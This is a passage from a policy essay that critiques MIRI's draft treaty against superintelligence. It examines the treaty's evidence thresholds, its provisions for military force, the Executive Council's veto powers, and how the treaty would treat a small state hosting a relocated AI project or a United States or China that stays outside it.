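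MIRI also argues that its draft could make war less likely. Governments that come to fear superintelligence may attack AI projects whether or not a treaty mentions force. The draft would give them inspections, a procedure for disputes and a list of milder measures to try first. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

Other advocates want governments to act before the danger is obvious. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for another warning shot. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a sharp and conservative legal line, because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go.

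Governments and experts disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. This treats every refusal as a failure to understand, but a government could follow the argument and still believe that its engineers can keep control, or that superintelligence is decades away.

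The draft also does too little to establish that a particular project is dangerous. Under Article II, any unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Renting enough H100s for 10^24 operations would cost less than a million dollars at two or three dollars an hour. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that amount without causing a catastrophe. If the draft had been in force when a non-party trained a similar model, Article XII could have made the data centre a military target. Someone who puts the overall risk from superintelligence at 10 percent could still think the risk from such a run is far lower.

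A strict threshold is a sensible trigger for an inspection but a terrible one for an air strike, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with an unnecessary strike.

A power this broad could also be abused, because any party may decide for itself that its evidence is credible. The Executive Council reviews the action, but it acts by consensus, and Article XII does not require a member to step aside when the Council reviews that member's own attack. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself, and could use the article to hold back a commercial rival. Mistaken or exaggerated intelligence is a realistic concern, since the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. The draft also protects civilians only where practical, "subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter, since it forbids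 attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, however important the mission.

MIRI acknowledges that a partly adopted treaty raises the chance of conflict and requires increasingly destabilising measures. Strikes can backfire even if they don't start a war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the bombing of the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret programme more clearly aimed at nuclear weapons. A similar move to secrecy would be especially damaging to a treaty that depends on knowing where AI chips are.

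The proposers are right that the size of the possible harm matters. When everyone could die, it may be reasonable to act on a 5 percent chance that a particular system will escape. But the coalition would still need evidence about that system.

### A small state that hosts a relocated project

Suppose the United States and China adopt the draft treaty. Before it takes effect, a company that opposes it moves its researchers and 10,000 H100s to a small country with cheap electricity. The country's government collects a licence fee and refuses to join the treaty. The company could exceed 10^24 operations there in little more than a day.

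The small state can fairly say that it had no part in making the rules. Joining would not help much, because Article XIV allows smaller parties to suggest amendments but lets the Executive Council ignore their suggestions. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, so the United States and China could change every other party's obligations without a vote. This falls well short of the accountability that Buchanan and Keohane require of a legitimate institution.

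The state's claim to decide for itself is weak, though, because the project may endanger people everywhere while the state gains little beyond a fee. The state is also exploiting an opportunity that exists only because other countries have stopped. The coalition could reasonably refuse to sell it chips from the first day, as long as it lifted the ban if the state accepted the training limits and inspections.

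Harsher measures would require a better treaty than the present draft. The table sets out what a holdout could reasonably ask for.

| Condition | What the draft provides | What the holdout could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | "Credible evidence", plus the presumption about runs above the limits | A finding about this project by scientists whom neither side chose alone |
| A say in the rules | No role for non-parties | A hearing before the coalition acts, and a vote on amendments if it joins |
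| Equal restraint | The same training limits for all parties, with exceptions that the United States or China can veto | Published exceptions, open to every country on the same terms |
| Review | Review by the Executive Council | Independent review, before the action unless there is an emergency |
| Expiry | Unlimited duration, with a conference every three years | Measures that lapse unless the coalition justifies them again |

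Scher and colleagues intend the halt to end eventually. They suggest lifting it after researchers have built up a long record of solving AI safety problems, but the articles do not turn this into a usable test. If the whole treaty had an expiry date, a holdout could prepare in secret and wait. It would be safer to let the training limits continue and put the time limit on sanctions and other measures against particular states. The coalition would then have to show every year or so that a country's project was still dangerous.

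The required evidence is also hard to get, because the small state controls access to the data centre. The coalition could offer inspectors from countries that the host trusts. If the host refused every reasonable offer, the coalition could fairly draw conclusions, but a refusal alone would not show that an attack was imminent.

The coalition would have little excuse for using force without the Security Council's authorization. The United States and China would both support action, so only Britain, France or Russia could veto it. If the coalition could not persuade those three and enough of the elected members that the project was dangerous, it should doubt its own evidence.

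### The United States or China as the holdout

The draft treaty does not work if either of its two leaders, the United States and China, refuses it. Suppose China and 150 other states adopt a revised version and the United States stays out. American companies design most AI chips, so the coalition could not easily cut the country off from them. It could still do considerable damage if Taiwan and the Netherlands joined, because Taiwan makes most of the chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. If China were the holdout, the coalition would mainly be extending export controls that the United States already applies.

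The United States and China would each veto any Security Council authorisation against them. An attack on either country's data centres could start a nuclear war, which would be a disaster even if the coalition were right about AI. In practice, the coalition could use only trade measures, diplomacy and legal claims based on the duty to take care against either country.

A superpower such as the United States would have less reason than a small state to complain about its say in the rules, since other governments would gladly have let it help write them. Its best argument for staying out would be that all states must be equally restrained. It would be giving up more than any other state, and it could reasonably refuse to stop while its rival might be cheating. The coalition could fairly blame the United States for staying out only if it offered inspections good enough to detect a secret project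 in China. If the coalition did offer them, the United States would have at least as strong a moral reason to stop as the small state, because its projects would be larger and probably more dangerous.

The coalition could act forcefully against the small state but not against the United States, which may seem unfair. Uneven enforcement does not by itself excuse the weaker offender, just as a speeding driver is not excused because the police failed to catch a faster car. But if American companies were already training far more powerful systems, destroying the small state's data centre would remove very little of the danger, so the coalition could hardly claim that force was necessary.
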